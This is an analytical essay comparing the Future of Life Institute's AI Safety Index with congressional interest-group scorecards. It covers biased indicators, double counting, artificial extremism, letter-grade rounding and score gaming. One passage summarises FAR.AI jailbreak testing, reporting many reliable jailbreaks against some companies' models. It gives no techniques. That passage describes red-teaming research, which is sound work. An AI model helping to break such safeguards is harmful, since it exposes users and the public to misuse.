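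Several indicators in the AI Safety Index also measure agreement or cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute organized the statement and calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement" in its grading sheets. Scoring companies on this endorsement is like a lobby scoring legislators on whether they co-sponsored the lobby's own bill.

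A third indicator, on companies' positions on AI regulation, works much like a small legislative scorecard inside the index. The Future of Life Institute records where companies stood on the European Union's AI Act, on state bills in California, New York and Illinois, and on proposals for federal law to override state rules. The domain's grading scale favors companies that support stronger standards. To earn an A, a company must be one that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", while "mixed or neutral positions" belong with a C. On a strict reading, a company that disclosed everything but stayed out of politics could not get an A for Information Sharing.

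The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. So it rates companies partly on whether they support its own causes, as interest groups do when they rate legislators. Readers expect this of a scorecard from a conservative or environmental lobby, but "AI Safety Index" sounds like a neutral measurement.

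Opposition to a particular bill is also weak evidence that a company doesn't care about safety. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety requirements on AI developers. Anthropic at first raised concerns about the bill and helped to change it. Its chief executive later said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A rater who recorded only the first position would have counted Anthropic as an opponent.

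If reviewers gave the ten Information Sharing indicators equal weight, the survey, the statement and the regulation indicator would together make up 5 percent of a company's overall score. A fourth indicator, on whether company leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk, would bring the total to 6.7 percent. That could easily decide which of two companies ranks higher if their scores are close, but not if they are far apart.

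The grades suggest that reviewers gave little weight to two of these indicators, signing the superintelligence statement and answering the survey. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive is the only company leader recorded as signing the statement. Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both companies got a D for Information Sharing. Anthropic got the highest grade in the domain, a B+, although the institute found only six current employees who had signed the statement and none from the company's leadership.

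### AI indicators that count the same thing twice

House Republicans voted more than fifty times to repeal or change the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law. Kisaalita points out that an observer learns nothing new about where a member stands from such repeated votes. If a scorecard included ten of them, they would appear as ten pieces of evidence but provide about as much information as one.

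Publishing a safety framework counts more than once in the AI Safety Index. A company needs one to do well in the Safety Frameworks domain. An indicator in Information Sharing also covers whether companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul. For this indicator, the grading sheet includes whether each signatory has published and carried out the framework it promised. The Future of Life Institute says in the sheet that the indicator "directly correlates" with the Safety Frameworks domain.

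A single act can also appear in two places. The superintelligence statement has its own indicator, but the signature of Z.ai's chief executive appears again as evidence of how openly the company discusses extreme risks. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop some of its binding safety commitments hurt its reputation in the Safety Frameworks domain. The decision also appears in the evidence for Information Sharing, where the institute contrasts it with the increasingly urgent warnings from Anthropic's chief executive.

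Repetition is sometimes justified. Four safety benchmarks that test similar behavior give a steadier reading than one, and a rater may want to give an important topic extra weight. The League of Conservation Voters did this openly when it counted one budget vote twice. An overlap between two domains is harder to spot because a reader would have to go through the grading sheets. Reviewers who notice it can ignore the second mention, but outsiders don't know whether they did.

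### Items that don't fit every developer

A checklist can also be unfair without any political aim, if some items suit one type of organization better than another. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains AI models and releases them for anyone to use, made this complaint about Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, soon after the first edition came out. It argued that the index penalized some kinds of developer because many indicators were about running a commercial product and had little to do with how open a developer was about its model.

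The complaint has some merit. One of Stanford's indicators covered statistics on where a model's users are. A company that runs a chatbot can look this up, but a group that releases a model for download may have no way to find out. Still, the effect on the ranking can't have been overwhelming, because Meta and the research collaboration BigScience, which had both released their models for download, took the top two places. Stanford kept the same 100 indicators for its second edition.

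The AI Safety Index has a clearer example in its indicator for whether a company has reported on its safety practices through a process set up by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done so, but none of the three Chinese companies has. The Future of Life Institute notes beside each Chinese company that it is not based in a G7 country. Reviewers can take the note into account, but it would be simpler to leave the indicator out for companies with no obvious reason to take part.

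### The case for the institute's choices

The best defense of the disputed indicators is that they are evidence of what companies want. Any company can say it takes safety seriously, but lobbying costs money and can change the law. OpenAI has endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill and called for global institutions that could slow development when necessary. Meanwhile, its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including requirements for safety tests before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund any such groups. Even so, a rater who looked only at official statements would miss this connection, which most readers would want to know about.

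The same argument supports the survey indicator, though less strongly. A company that answers questions about its whistleblowing rules gives outsiders information they can't get elsewhere. The argument is weakest for the superintelligence statement. A company might decline to sign because it is reckless, but it might equally think that a ban is impractical or would help less careful rivals. Signing also requires little of a company, just as voting for a doomed amendment requires little of a legislator.

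The Future of Life Institute also has outside experts do the grading. They can disregard any indicator, and the institute invites them on the grading sheets to criticize the method. Legislator scorecards lack this safeguard, since a lobby's own staff usually pick the votes and decide which side was right. But the institute still chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and selects the experts. Reviewers can ignore the superintelligence statement much more easily than they can add a topic on which the staff collected no evidence.

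Finally, the institute publishes its criteria. Each of the 37 indicators has a definition and, in the grading sheets, an explanation of why it matters, so a critic can see what to object to. The 1938 grades had no such explanation. But a critic can't remove an indicator and work out the new result, as anyone can with a vote on a scorecard, because reviewers grade only whole domains.

### What changes when a domain is left out

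The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so one way to test the choice of items is to remove a whole domain and recalculate. Information Sharing and Existential Safety are both worth trying. Information Sharing contains the indicators that reward agreement with the Future of Life Institute, and Existential Safety reflects the institute's priorities more than any other domain. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, but it included the domain because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need.

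The institute gives domain results only as letters, so the recalculated scores below are ranges. They assume that it rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter, as it does with overall scores. For example, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 became a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.45–2.53 (C+) | 2.85–2.93 (B-) |
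| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.14–2.20 (C) | 2.40–2.48 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.81–1.87 (C-) | 2.15–2.21 (C) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.24–1.32 (D or D+) | 1.44–1.58 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.80–0.86 (D-) | 0.92–1.06 (D- or D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.78–0.84 (D-) | 0.90–1.04 (D- or D) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.52–0.58 (F) | 0.64–0.78 (F or D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.36–0.42 (F) | 0.42–0.56 (F) |
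| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.20–0.26 (F) | 0.26–0.40 (F) |

Leaving out either Existential Safety or Information Sharing would barely change the ranking. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores were 0.01 apart, might swap places. But some grades would change. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, so the institute could not have reported that no company did better than a C+. Leaving out Information Sharing would lower nearly every company's score, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the institute had designed that domain to embarrass companies that disagree with it.

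Kisaalita found something similar in the teachers' union's ratings, where a questionable choice of items barely changed the order of legislators. The order held because members of Congress line up in much the same way on most subjects. The AI companies also rank similarly across domains, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind holding the top three places in every one. This may be because companies that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. But many reviewers grade several domains, and their general impression of a company could affect all their grades for it.

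The domains agree less on the lower-ranked companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for Current Harms, well ahead of Meta's D-, so an index of that domain alone would rank them above Meta. Items from outside the index can separate even the top three. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's model was far cheaper to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

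## Do ratings exaggerate the gaps between those they rate?

A rating can rank everyone correctly and still distort the gaps between them. The choice of votes seldom changes the order of legislators much, and leaving out a domain barely changes the order of the AI companies. But readers also notice the gaps between scores. A senator who scores 48 percent looks like a different kind of politician from one who scores 8 percent, and a company that fails looks much worse than one that gets a D-.

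A scorecard can exaggerate the gaps between legislators even if the rater counts every vote correctly. James Snyder explained how in 1992 and named the effect "artificial extremism".

### How similar votes push scores apart

Suppose a conservative group scores a set of votes, and a member sides with the group on exactly the votes whose cutpoints lie to the left of the member's ideal point, *x*. The member's score is then *F*(*x*), the share of cutpoints to the left of *x*. A member to the right of 60 percent of the cutpoints scores 60.

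The gap between two members' scores is therefore the share of cutpoints that fall between them. If the group picks many votes that happen to divide two like-minded members, the two will look like opponents.

The table shows how four members would score on two scorecards. The cutpoints range from -1 to 1 on the even scorecard and from -0.25 to 0.25 on the bunched one.

| Member's ideal point | Score on the even scorecard | Score on the bunched scorecard |
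|---|---|---|
| -0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| -0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 100 |

The member at -0.2 scores 40 on the even scorecard, because its cutpoints cover 2 units of the line and 0.8 units of that range lie to the member's left. The same member scores 10 on the bunched scorecard, because its cutpoints cover 0.5 units and only 0.05 units lie to the member's left.

The members hold the same views in both cases, but the two moderates are 20 points apart on the even scorecard and 80 points apart on the bunched one. Scores can't go below 0 or above 100, so stretching the middle squeezes the ends. The members at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, are 30 points apart on the even scorecard and only 10 on the bunched one. Someone who saw only the bunched scores would conclude that there were two opposing camps, and wouldn't know that the moderates are closer to each other than to the more extreme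 members on their own sides.

Correlation is a poor way to detect exaggerated gaps. The two sets of scores in the table have a correlation of 0.91, even though one of them quadruples the gap between the moderates. High correlations like those Kisaalita found for the teachers' union are much better evidence that a rating puts legislators in the right order than that it gets the distances between them right.

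Cutpoints, the positions that divide yes votes from no votes, bunch near the middle when groups prefer close votes. If members vote along a left-right line, the cutpoint of a 51–49 vote is near the middle member, while that of a 90–10 vote is far toward one end. Groups have good reasons to prefer close votes, since these tend to be the contested ones and separate friends from enemies most efficiently. Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999), in *The R2 = .93*, quote Snyder's conclusion that ratings with too few lopsided votes "will exaggerate the degree of extremism" among legislators.

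Real legislators are less predictable than the ones in this model. They sometimes vote against their usual side to help a local industry or a personal cause, which makes the jump from 10 to 90 less abrupt but doesn't change the direction of the distortion.

### Harder tests and bunched opponents

A group can also pick votes with cutpoints off to one side. If the conservative group chose only votes with cutpoints between 0 and 0.5, the same four members would score 0, 0, 40 and 100. The two on the left would look identical, while the two on the right would be 60 points apart. A group might well want this, because it already knows that it dislikes its opponents and finds it more useful to learn which of its friends are reliable.

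Brunell and colleagues looked for this pattern in ratings from 1971 to 1996, adjusted for comparison across years. The scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) gave House Republicans averaged 16.7, with a standard deviation of 18.7. House Democrats' scores averaged 63.8 and were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 28.1. The American Conservative Union's ratings fit the theory less well. Its scores for House Democrats did peak between 0 and 10, but their standard deviation was 24.2, larger than the Republicans' 21.8.

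Zeros were especially uninformative. The Conservative Union gave House members a zero 1,031 times. The ADA gave a perfect 100 in only 18.5 percent of those cases, and 90 or more in 44 percent. So in most of these cases, a member whom the Conservative Union rated completely liberal had failed to vote the ADA's way more than once. A zero from the ADA was a somewhat better sign of conservatism, but the Conservative Union still gave a perfect score only 30 percent of the time.

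### The gap between Manchin and Collins

In the Conservative Union's 2017 ratings, Joe Manchin scored 8 percent and Susan Collins 48, with no senator in between. This looks like a good example of artificial extremism, because NOMINATE put the two only 0.053 apart, less than 3 percent of its scale. If Snyder's model is roughly right, about 40 percent of the votes the Conservative Union used had cutpoints between the two senators.

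If the cutpoints had been spread evenly along NOMINATE's scale, Manchin and Collins would have been rated about 3 points apart, and Manchin would have been about 35 points above the most liberal Democrat. In the actual ratings, he was at most 8 points above any Democrat.

Party-line votes explain how so many cutpoints could land between Manchin and Collins. Manchin was the most conservative Democrat and Collins the most liberal Republican, so any vote that split the parties perfectly had its cutpoint between them. The vote on the Senate's rules before Neil Gorsuch's confirmation was one example. On a scorecard of 25 votes, ten such votes would produce the whole 40-point gap.

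Still, the two senators were probably further apart than 3 points would suggest. The trade publication CQ, formerly *Congressional Quarterly*, counts how often members break with their party on votes that set most Democrats against most Republicans. In 2018 Manchin did so 53.3 percent of the time and Collins 16.9 percent, so he sided with the Republicans on a little over half of these votes and she did on about 83 percent, a gap of roughly 30 points. These votes divide the parties by definition, so they have some of the same bias as the Conservative Union's list, but the scale alone doesn't explain a gap that large.

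The Conservative Union's zeros for Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly are harder to defend. In 2018 each broke with the Democrats on about 46 percent of party-line votes. Both were seeking reelection that year in Republican-leaning states, which may have raised the figure, but they are very unlikely to have gone from never voting conservative to doing so nearly half the time in a few months.

### Can anyone undo the distortion?

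Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, argued that the way groups calculate their ratings can make the ratings a poor guide to what legislators want, and he developed a technique for adjusting them. He tested it on computer simulations, where a researcher can set legislators' true preferences and then check how well a rating recovers them. The adjusted ratings recovered those preferences better than the originals did, and Herron then adjusted the ADA's historical ratings.

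A researcher who knows where the cutpoints lie can work back from a member's score to their position. In the worked example, a score of 10 belongs to the member at -0.8 on the even scorecard and to the member at -0.2 on the bunched one. But no adjustment can distinguish between members whom the votes didn't separate, such as those to the left of -0.25, who all score zero on the bunched scorecard.

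Combining two groups' ratings may not remove their errors. Brunell and colleagues suggested a statistical method that uses the Conservative Union's scores to correct for errors in the ADA's. But *Interest Group Ratings and Regression Inconsistency* (2017) argues that this doesn't fix the problem, because the errors in the two sets of ratings are correlated. That makes sense if both groups prefer to score close votes, since they could then make similar errors despite their opposite politics.

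Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, doubted that artificial extremism did much harm to research. Scholars had used the ratings to test whether congressional committees attract members with unusually extreme views. Bunched cutpoints could hide such extremism because they narrow the gap between the scores of moderates and extremists on the same side. In the worked example, a committee of members at 0.8 would outscore a group of members at 0.2 by 30 points on the even scorecard but by only 10 on the bunched one. Krehbiel found that the bias does run in this direction on average, though not in every case, but that it was small and unlikely to lead researchers to the wrong conclusion.

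His objection works well for scholars who average over many legislators. It is less reassuring for a voter comparing two moderates, because the model predicts the largest errors there.

### A test that came out the other way

Snyder used ratings from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when parties had less control over their members. Kisaalita wanted to know whether artificial extremism was limited to that period, so she examined the House votes that the ADA and the Conservative Union scored from 1980 to 2017.

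For each year she built a benchmark out of the most informative votes she could find. She divided the left-right line into 20 equal segments and, from the votes with cutpoints in each segment, picked the one that most cleanly separated the members on its left from those on its right. This spread the benchmark's cutpoints along the line, much like those on the even scorecard. She then estimated every member's position three times, once from the benchmark votes and once from each group's votes. If the groups were exaggerating polarization, the parties should have looked further apart on the groups' votes than on the benchmark.

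| Votes used | Distance between the parties' averages | Variance among Republicans | Variance among Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| American Conservative Union | 1.83 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Americans for Democratic Action | 1.83 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The parties looked about 12 percent closer together on the votes the groups chose, and each party looked more divided. The results support only half of the theory that groups spread out their friends and bunch their opponents. Both groups spread out their friends more than the benchmark did, but they spread out their opponents too.

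Kisaalita thinks the groups' motives have changed. With the parties already far apart, a group gains little by showing that Democrats differ from Republicans. It can gain more by picking votes that split its own side, which let it put pressure on waverers and perhaps encourage primary challenges to them. This is plausible, but she infers the motives from the votes and has no records like the letters and minutes Charnock found for an earlier period.

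Her test is also weaker evidence about published scores than it seems. The positions she compares come from a statistical model that estimates each vote's cutpoint and adjusts for it, which corrects for much of the bunching that worried Snyder. Newspaper readers see only the raw percentage. Her benchmark may also be more partisan than it looks. In a polarized House, the votes that separate members most cleanly are often party-line votes, and a test made of them could itself widen the measured gap between the parties.

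What her results do count against is the idea that groups always choose votes that drive the parties apart.

### Maybe Congress really is polarized

Scores that cluster near 0 and 100 might be accurate. In *Single-Dimension Senatorial Scorecards*, Smith and Ruiz (2015) collected 261 sets of Senate ratings issued between 2007 and 2012 by nine interest groups, whose subjects included civil liberties, taxes, the environment and religious values. They plotted each group's scores and compared the shape of each distribution with those of NOMINATE and *National Journal*'s ratings, neither of which comes from an advocacy group.

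Nearly all the plots had two humps, one for each party, and few senators in between. NOMINATE and *National Journal* also showed a divided Senate. The ADA's and the Conservative Union's scores were only slightly more spread out. Smith and Ruiz conclude that the Senate itself is polarized, and that the ratings are less extreme than scholars had believed.

They compared the shapes mostly by eye, and some of their evidence is consistent with Snyder's argument. *National Journal*'s ratings had more senators in the middle than the interest groups' did. The one exception to the two humps was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, whose scores formed roughly a single hump even though it rated the same senators in the same years. A real divide between the parties evidently doesn't produce two camps on every scorecard, so the choice of votes must still matter.

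These findings can be reconciled. In Snyder's model, switching from the even scorecard to the bunched one widens the gap between members at -0.8 and 0.8 by only 20 points, from 80 to 100, but widens the gap between members at -0.2 and 0.2 by 60. If most legislators have moved away from the middle, as NOMINATE suggests, ratings will misplace most of them only slightly. The few who remain in the middle will still look far more partisan than they are.

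A scorecard based on few votes can make small differences look large. The American Civil Liberties Union rated senators in the 2011–2012 Congress on just five votes, so two senators who differed on a single vote ended up 20 points apart. AI safety grades are also coarse, because readers usually see a letter grade.

### Does the AI Safety Index favor items that separate companies?

The Future of Life Institute says its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) focused on areas "where meaningful differences between companies were identifiable". This seems similar to interest groups' preference for close votes, and it could also exaggerate the gaps between those rated.

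A rater who leaves out everything the companies have in common will make them look more different than they are. Suppose one company passes 8 of 10 items and another passes 4, which puts them 40 percentage points apart. If the rater adds ten items that both companies fail, their scores fall to 40 and 20 percent. If it adds ten that both pass, their scores rise to 90 and 70 percent. Either way, the gap shrinks to 20 points.

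The institute's statement, though, comes from a passage about the limits of what companies disclose, and it is mainly about evidence. The institute seems to have been looking for topics on which it could find facts, not topics that would embarrass somebody.

The grading is also more lenient than a scorecard's, because a company that falls short of a standard can get partial credit on a 13-step scale from A+ to F. A scorecard gives a senator no credit for almost voting the right way.

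The institute doesn't publish a score for each indicator, so nobody can calculate the index's cutpoints or adjust for them as Herron did. But some of the evidence is yes-or-no. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Two companies published a whistleblowing policy, five published a safety framework, and five answered the survey.

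These five items divide the companies in different places, which suggests that the index is less bunched than Snyder's example, though five items are too few to settle the question. But several of them are hard to pass, and a hard test tends to spread out the strongest performers and leave the rest together at the bottom, as the ADA's votes did with Republicans.

Existential Safety is the hardest part of the index. Including it lowers most companies' overall scores and narrows the gap between the best and worst companies, so an interest group that wanted to show large gaps would have dropped it. Anthropic's overall score is 2.33 points higher than Mistral's. Without Existential Safety, the difference would be between about 2.5 and 2.7 points.

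So the domain makes the whole industry look bad but doesn't exaggerate the differences between companies. A company might fairly complain that the standard is too strict, but not that this part of the index was rigged to help a rival.

### What rounding does to the letters

The institute creates a different problem by rounding scores down to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, though it was only 0.04 short of a B-. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised six of the nine.

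| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of the institute's headline findings depend on its rule of rounding grades down. If it had rounded to the nearest letter grade, the best company would have had a B- instead of a C+, and one company would have failed instead of three. The rule is still reasonable, since the institute applies it to everyone, and a student who needs 2.7 for a B- doesn't usually get one with a 2.66.

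Letter grades also hide some gaps and magnify others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although their scores were 0.27 apart. Alibaba Cloud and xAI were only 0.22 apart, but Alibaba Cloud passed and xAI failed.

Most steps between letter grades are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from a D- to an F is worth 0.7. A reviewer's choice between poor and failing therefore affects a company's score more than a choice between good and very good. An F also covers a wide range of scores, so two companies with an F in the same domain could be almost 0.7 points apart there.

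Readers can compare companies better if they ignore the letter grades and look at the scores. To its credit, the institute prints both in the same table.

### Are there two clusters of companies?

According to The American Bazaar, the institute's Sabina Nong described "two clusters of companies" when the previous edition came out in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were leading, in that order, and the other five companies were on the next tier. The headline of the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*) went further, ending with the words "as Top Performers Widen the Gap".

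The scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) support the description. The three leading companies scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08, and the other five scored 1.17, 1.12, 1.10, 1.02 and 0.98. The gap of 0.91 between the groups was nearly five times the spread among the lower five, so no reasonable rounding would have hidden it.

The description fits the Summer 2026 scores less well. Google DeepMind was still 0.69 points ahead of the next company, Meta, but Meta was 0.44 ahead of Z.ai, and the companies below Meta were more spread out than before. The institute now describes a leading group, a "next tier" of Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and three failing companies. This grouping follows the letter grades rather than the gaps between scores. Meta and Alibaba Cloud share a tier, although the gap between them is twice the gap between Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which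 is outside that tier.

Averages can also make a divide look clearer than it is in any single domain. The next table compares the lowest-graded of the three leaders with the highest-graded of the other companies in each domain, and gives the number of steps on the grading scale between them. The pair isn't always the same.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Steps | Summer 2026 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
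| Risk Assessment | C+ and D+ | 3 | C+ and D+ | 3 |
| Current Harms | C- and D+ | 1 | C and C- | 1 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ and D+ | 3 | C and C- | 1 |
| Existential Safety | D and F | 2 | D and F | 2 |
| Governance & Accountability | C- and D+ | 1 | C- and D+ | 1 |
| Information Sharing | C and C | 0 | B- and D+ | 4 |

The three leading companies are often only a little ahead of their nearest rival in a domain, and the overall gap looks so large partly because that rival differs from domain to domain. In the Winter 2025 edition, xAI matched Google DeepMind on Information Sharing. In the Summer 2026 edition, some company outside the leading three came within one grade step of them in half of the domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came close on Current Harms but did badly on Safety Frameworks, while Meta did the reverse. Judging by the grades, the lead is still real, since no other company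 beat a leader in any domain in either edition.

The widest gaps in the Summer 2026 edition were in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, two domains that depend heavily on what a company publishes. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* had already attributed the largest gaps partly to "limited disclosure". The Summer 2026 edition says that most of the lower-ranked companies gave reviewers little of substance to assess in Risk Assessment. It also acknowledges that it is difficult "to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation".

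Nondisclosure can therefore exaggerate the gaps between companies, much as bunched votes exaggerate the gaps between legislators. A company that runs mediocre tests and describes them might get a D. A company that runs the same tests without disclosing them might get an F, as might a company that runs no tests. Penalizing secrecy is reasonable, since outsiders have no reason to trust a company that won't disclose what it does. But the gap between the two clusters is best read as a difference in both openness and safety, and outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from each.

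### Wide gaps in direct tests

The gaps don't shrink when researchers test the models themselves, which suggests that they don't come only from disclosure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking the safeguards on four leading models varied by more than a hundredfold. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for xAI's and Google's models, and none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

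These results also depend on a cutpoint, because an attack counts only if it works on more than three quarters of requests. An attack that worked on 70 percent of requests for one model and 80 percent for another would count against only the second. But near misses are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds and none. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found was to a known type of attack that other companies already defend against. The gap seems to reflect how much work each company had put into its safeguards.

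However, the tests divide the companies differently from the institute's clusters. Google DeepMind is one of the three leaders in the index, but its model was in the weaker group with xAI's. The institute's identical Risk Assessment grades for the three leaders hide this difference. The tests covered only four companies and one kind of danger, so they can't replace the overall ranking, but they suggest that a company's place in the leading cluster is a poor guide to how hard its models are to misuse.

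Other direct measurements produce much smaller gaps. Alibaba Cloud and xAI, for example, were not far apart on the HELM Safety benchmark, despite their very different grades for Current Harms. Reviewers warned that good benchmark results show little more than "basic functionality". If they are right, the benchmark is so easy that the companies' scores bunch together near the top, just as weak performers' scores bunch together near the bottom on a hard test. The gap between two companies has no neutral size, because it depends on how hard the test is.

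One reviewer was more worried about how companies use the gaps, and accused them of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The Existential Safety grades fit this complaint. A customer who chooses Anthropic over Google DeepMind for its higher overall grade, a C+ rather than a C, is choosing a company with a D+ rather than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

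## Can the rated raise their scores without changing what matters?

Raters are responsible for bunched votes and harsh rounding, but legislators and companies also respond to their grades, sometimes by *gaming* them, which means raising a score without improving what the rater set out to measure. A company that hires more testers to get a better grade has probably become a little safer, whatever its motive, but rewriting a policy document to get the same grade may not change anything else.

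### Voting the group's way when it counts

Interest groups often announce in advance that they will score a vote, because they hope to influence it. A legislator who wants a good score can side with the group on those votes and ignore its position on the rest.

Roberts and Bell (2008), in *Scoring the Senate*, analyzed how parties, elections and interest groups affected senators' votes. Party leaders generally got the results they wanted, but some senators were willing to break with their party when particular groups had announced that they would include a vote on their scorecards.

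These two findings may be connected. When leaders expect to win comfortably, a senator can defect and get a higher score without changing the outcome, and the leaders have little reason to object. The findings don't prove that this happens. They also don't isolate the effect of the scorecard, because a group is likely to announce the votes it cares about most, which are also the ones on which it lobbies hardest.

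On some scored votes, an interest group opposes the leaders of the party it usually supports. Harbridge-Young and Snead (2025), in *Interest Groups And Intra-Party Conflict On Scored Votes*, found that this happens more often to the majority party than to the minority, and that parties are less united when it does. The groups may be pulling members away from their leaders, or they may feel freer to oppose the leaders when the party is already divided.

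Party leaders can help their members' scores too, since the majority decides much of what comes to a vote. The House's many votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act gave Republicans repeated chances to record their opposition while Barack Obama could still veto the result. Leaders can also keep an awkward proposal off the floor, so there is no vote to score.

House procedure gives members a subtler way to protect their scores. Before debating a major bill, the House usually votes on a "rule" that sets the terms of debate, and members of the majority party are expected to support it. A member can vote for the rule and then vote against the bill when it is sure to pass. A scorecard that counts only the final vote would give that member full credit for opposing a bill they had helped bring to the floor.

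### The rise and decline of Heritage Action's scorecard

The conservative group Heritage Action closed off this last route by scoring votes on rules. A former Republican leadership aide told the Washington news site NOTUS that most other scorecards covered only final votes. The aide said the party's leaders were furious because the new practice exposed how little control they had over the floor.

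In the 2010s Heritage Action was among the most feared groups in Washington. It announced "key votes" and updated its scores in real time, so members could hear from angry constituents while an issue was still being debated. Some also faced primary challengers. Dave Brat cited Eric Cantor's lifetime score of 52 percent as a reason for running against him in the primary. Brat won, and Cantor became the first sitting House majority leader to lose his seat. The defeat had many possible causes, but other Republicans would have noticed it.

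Congressional staff still ask Heritage Action which votes it plans to score, according to a spokesperson for the group. Some call in frustration because their boss missed a vote and lost a chance to raise their score. These staff are treating votes partly as a way to earn points, but their calls don't show that any legislator changed a vote. Josh Hawley, the only senator with a perfect score when NOTUS reported on the group, said he had never changed a vote because of a score. A Republican strategist pointed out that no lawmaker would admit to following an outside group.

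By then, during Donald Trump's years out of office, the scorecard had lost much of its influence. A former senior official at the Heritage Foundation, the group's parent organization, said that a bad score no longer mattered much if Trump thought well of the member. Heritage Action denied that its influence had declined. Representative Mike Kelly of Pennsylvania, a close Trump ally, scored 49 percent, down from 96 in the previous Congress, and said he didn't follow the scorecard.

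Kelly's views are unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Republicans had won control of the House in the meantime, so their leaders now needed votes for compromises, which fits Harbridge-Young and Snead's finding about majority parties. The episode also suggests that the scorecard's power had come from the threat a low score posed to a member's career. Heritage Action was still publishing scores in real time, but that threat had gone. AI companies don't face primary challengers, so a bad grade can hurt them only if customers, employees, investors or governments act on it.

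### When the rater wants the change

Whether changing a vote to raise a score counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. The groups that Charnock studied wanted their scores to change Congress. If a senator supports such a group's bill only to protect a score, the group has still succeeded, because the vote counts as much as a sincere one. But the vote misleads anyone who uses the score to judge what the senator believes or would do when not being rated.

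Raters of AI companies also want to change behavior. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced Stanford's ratings, says it aims to encourage developers to share more information. If a company shares more only to raise its score, outsiders still learn something.

Safety is harder to rate than voting because much of the evidence consists of documents such as safety policies, which describe what a company intends to do, whereas a vote is itself the act that the scorecard counts. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that public messaging from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from what their companies did, and the institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

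### Publishing a weak safety framework

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute says they have "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

xAI's framework is the best test of whether this tactic works. According to the institute, the company has no procedure that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing a model, so its thresholds are effectively non-binding. xAI got a D for Safety Frameworks. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no framework at all, got a D-. One step on the grading scale in one domain is worth about 0.05 points overall, so a weak framework seems to have gained xAI very little. Reviewers who read the document can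 refuse to reward it.

A checklist is easier to satisfy. Stanford's index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn the same point for disclosing a lax risk threshold as for disclosing a strict one.

The new frameworks contain some improvements. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published their updates as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that harmful manipulation, one of the added risks, is named in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The law is therefore more likely than a grade to have prompted that addition.

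### Advice on getting a better grade

The Future of Life Institute also tells each company how to raise its scores "with relatively modest effort". Most of the advice would require real changes, and some of it would take much more than modest effort. The institute recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group, and that xAI build a substantial safety team.

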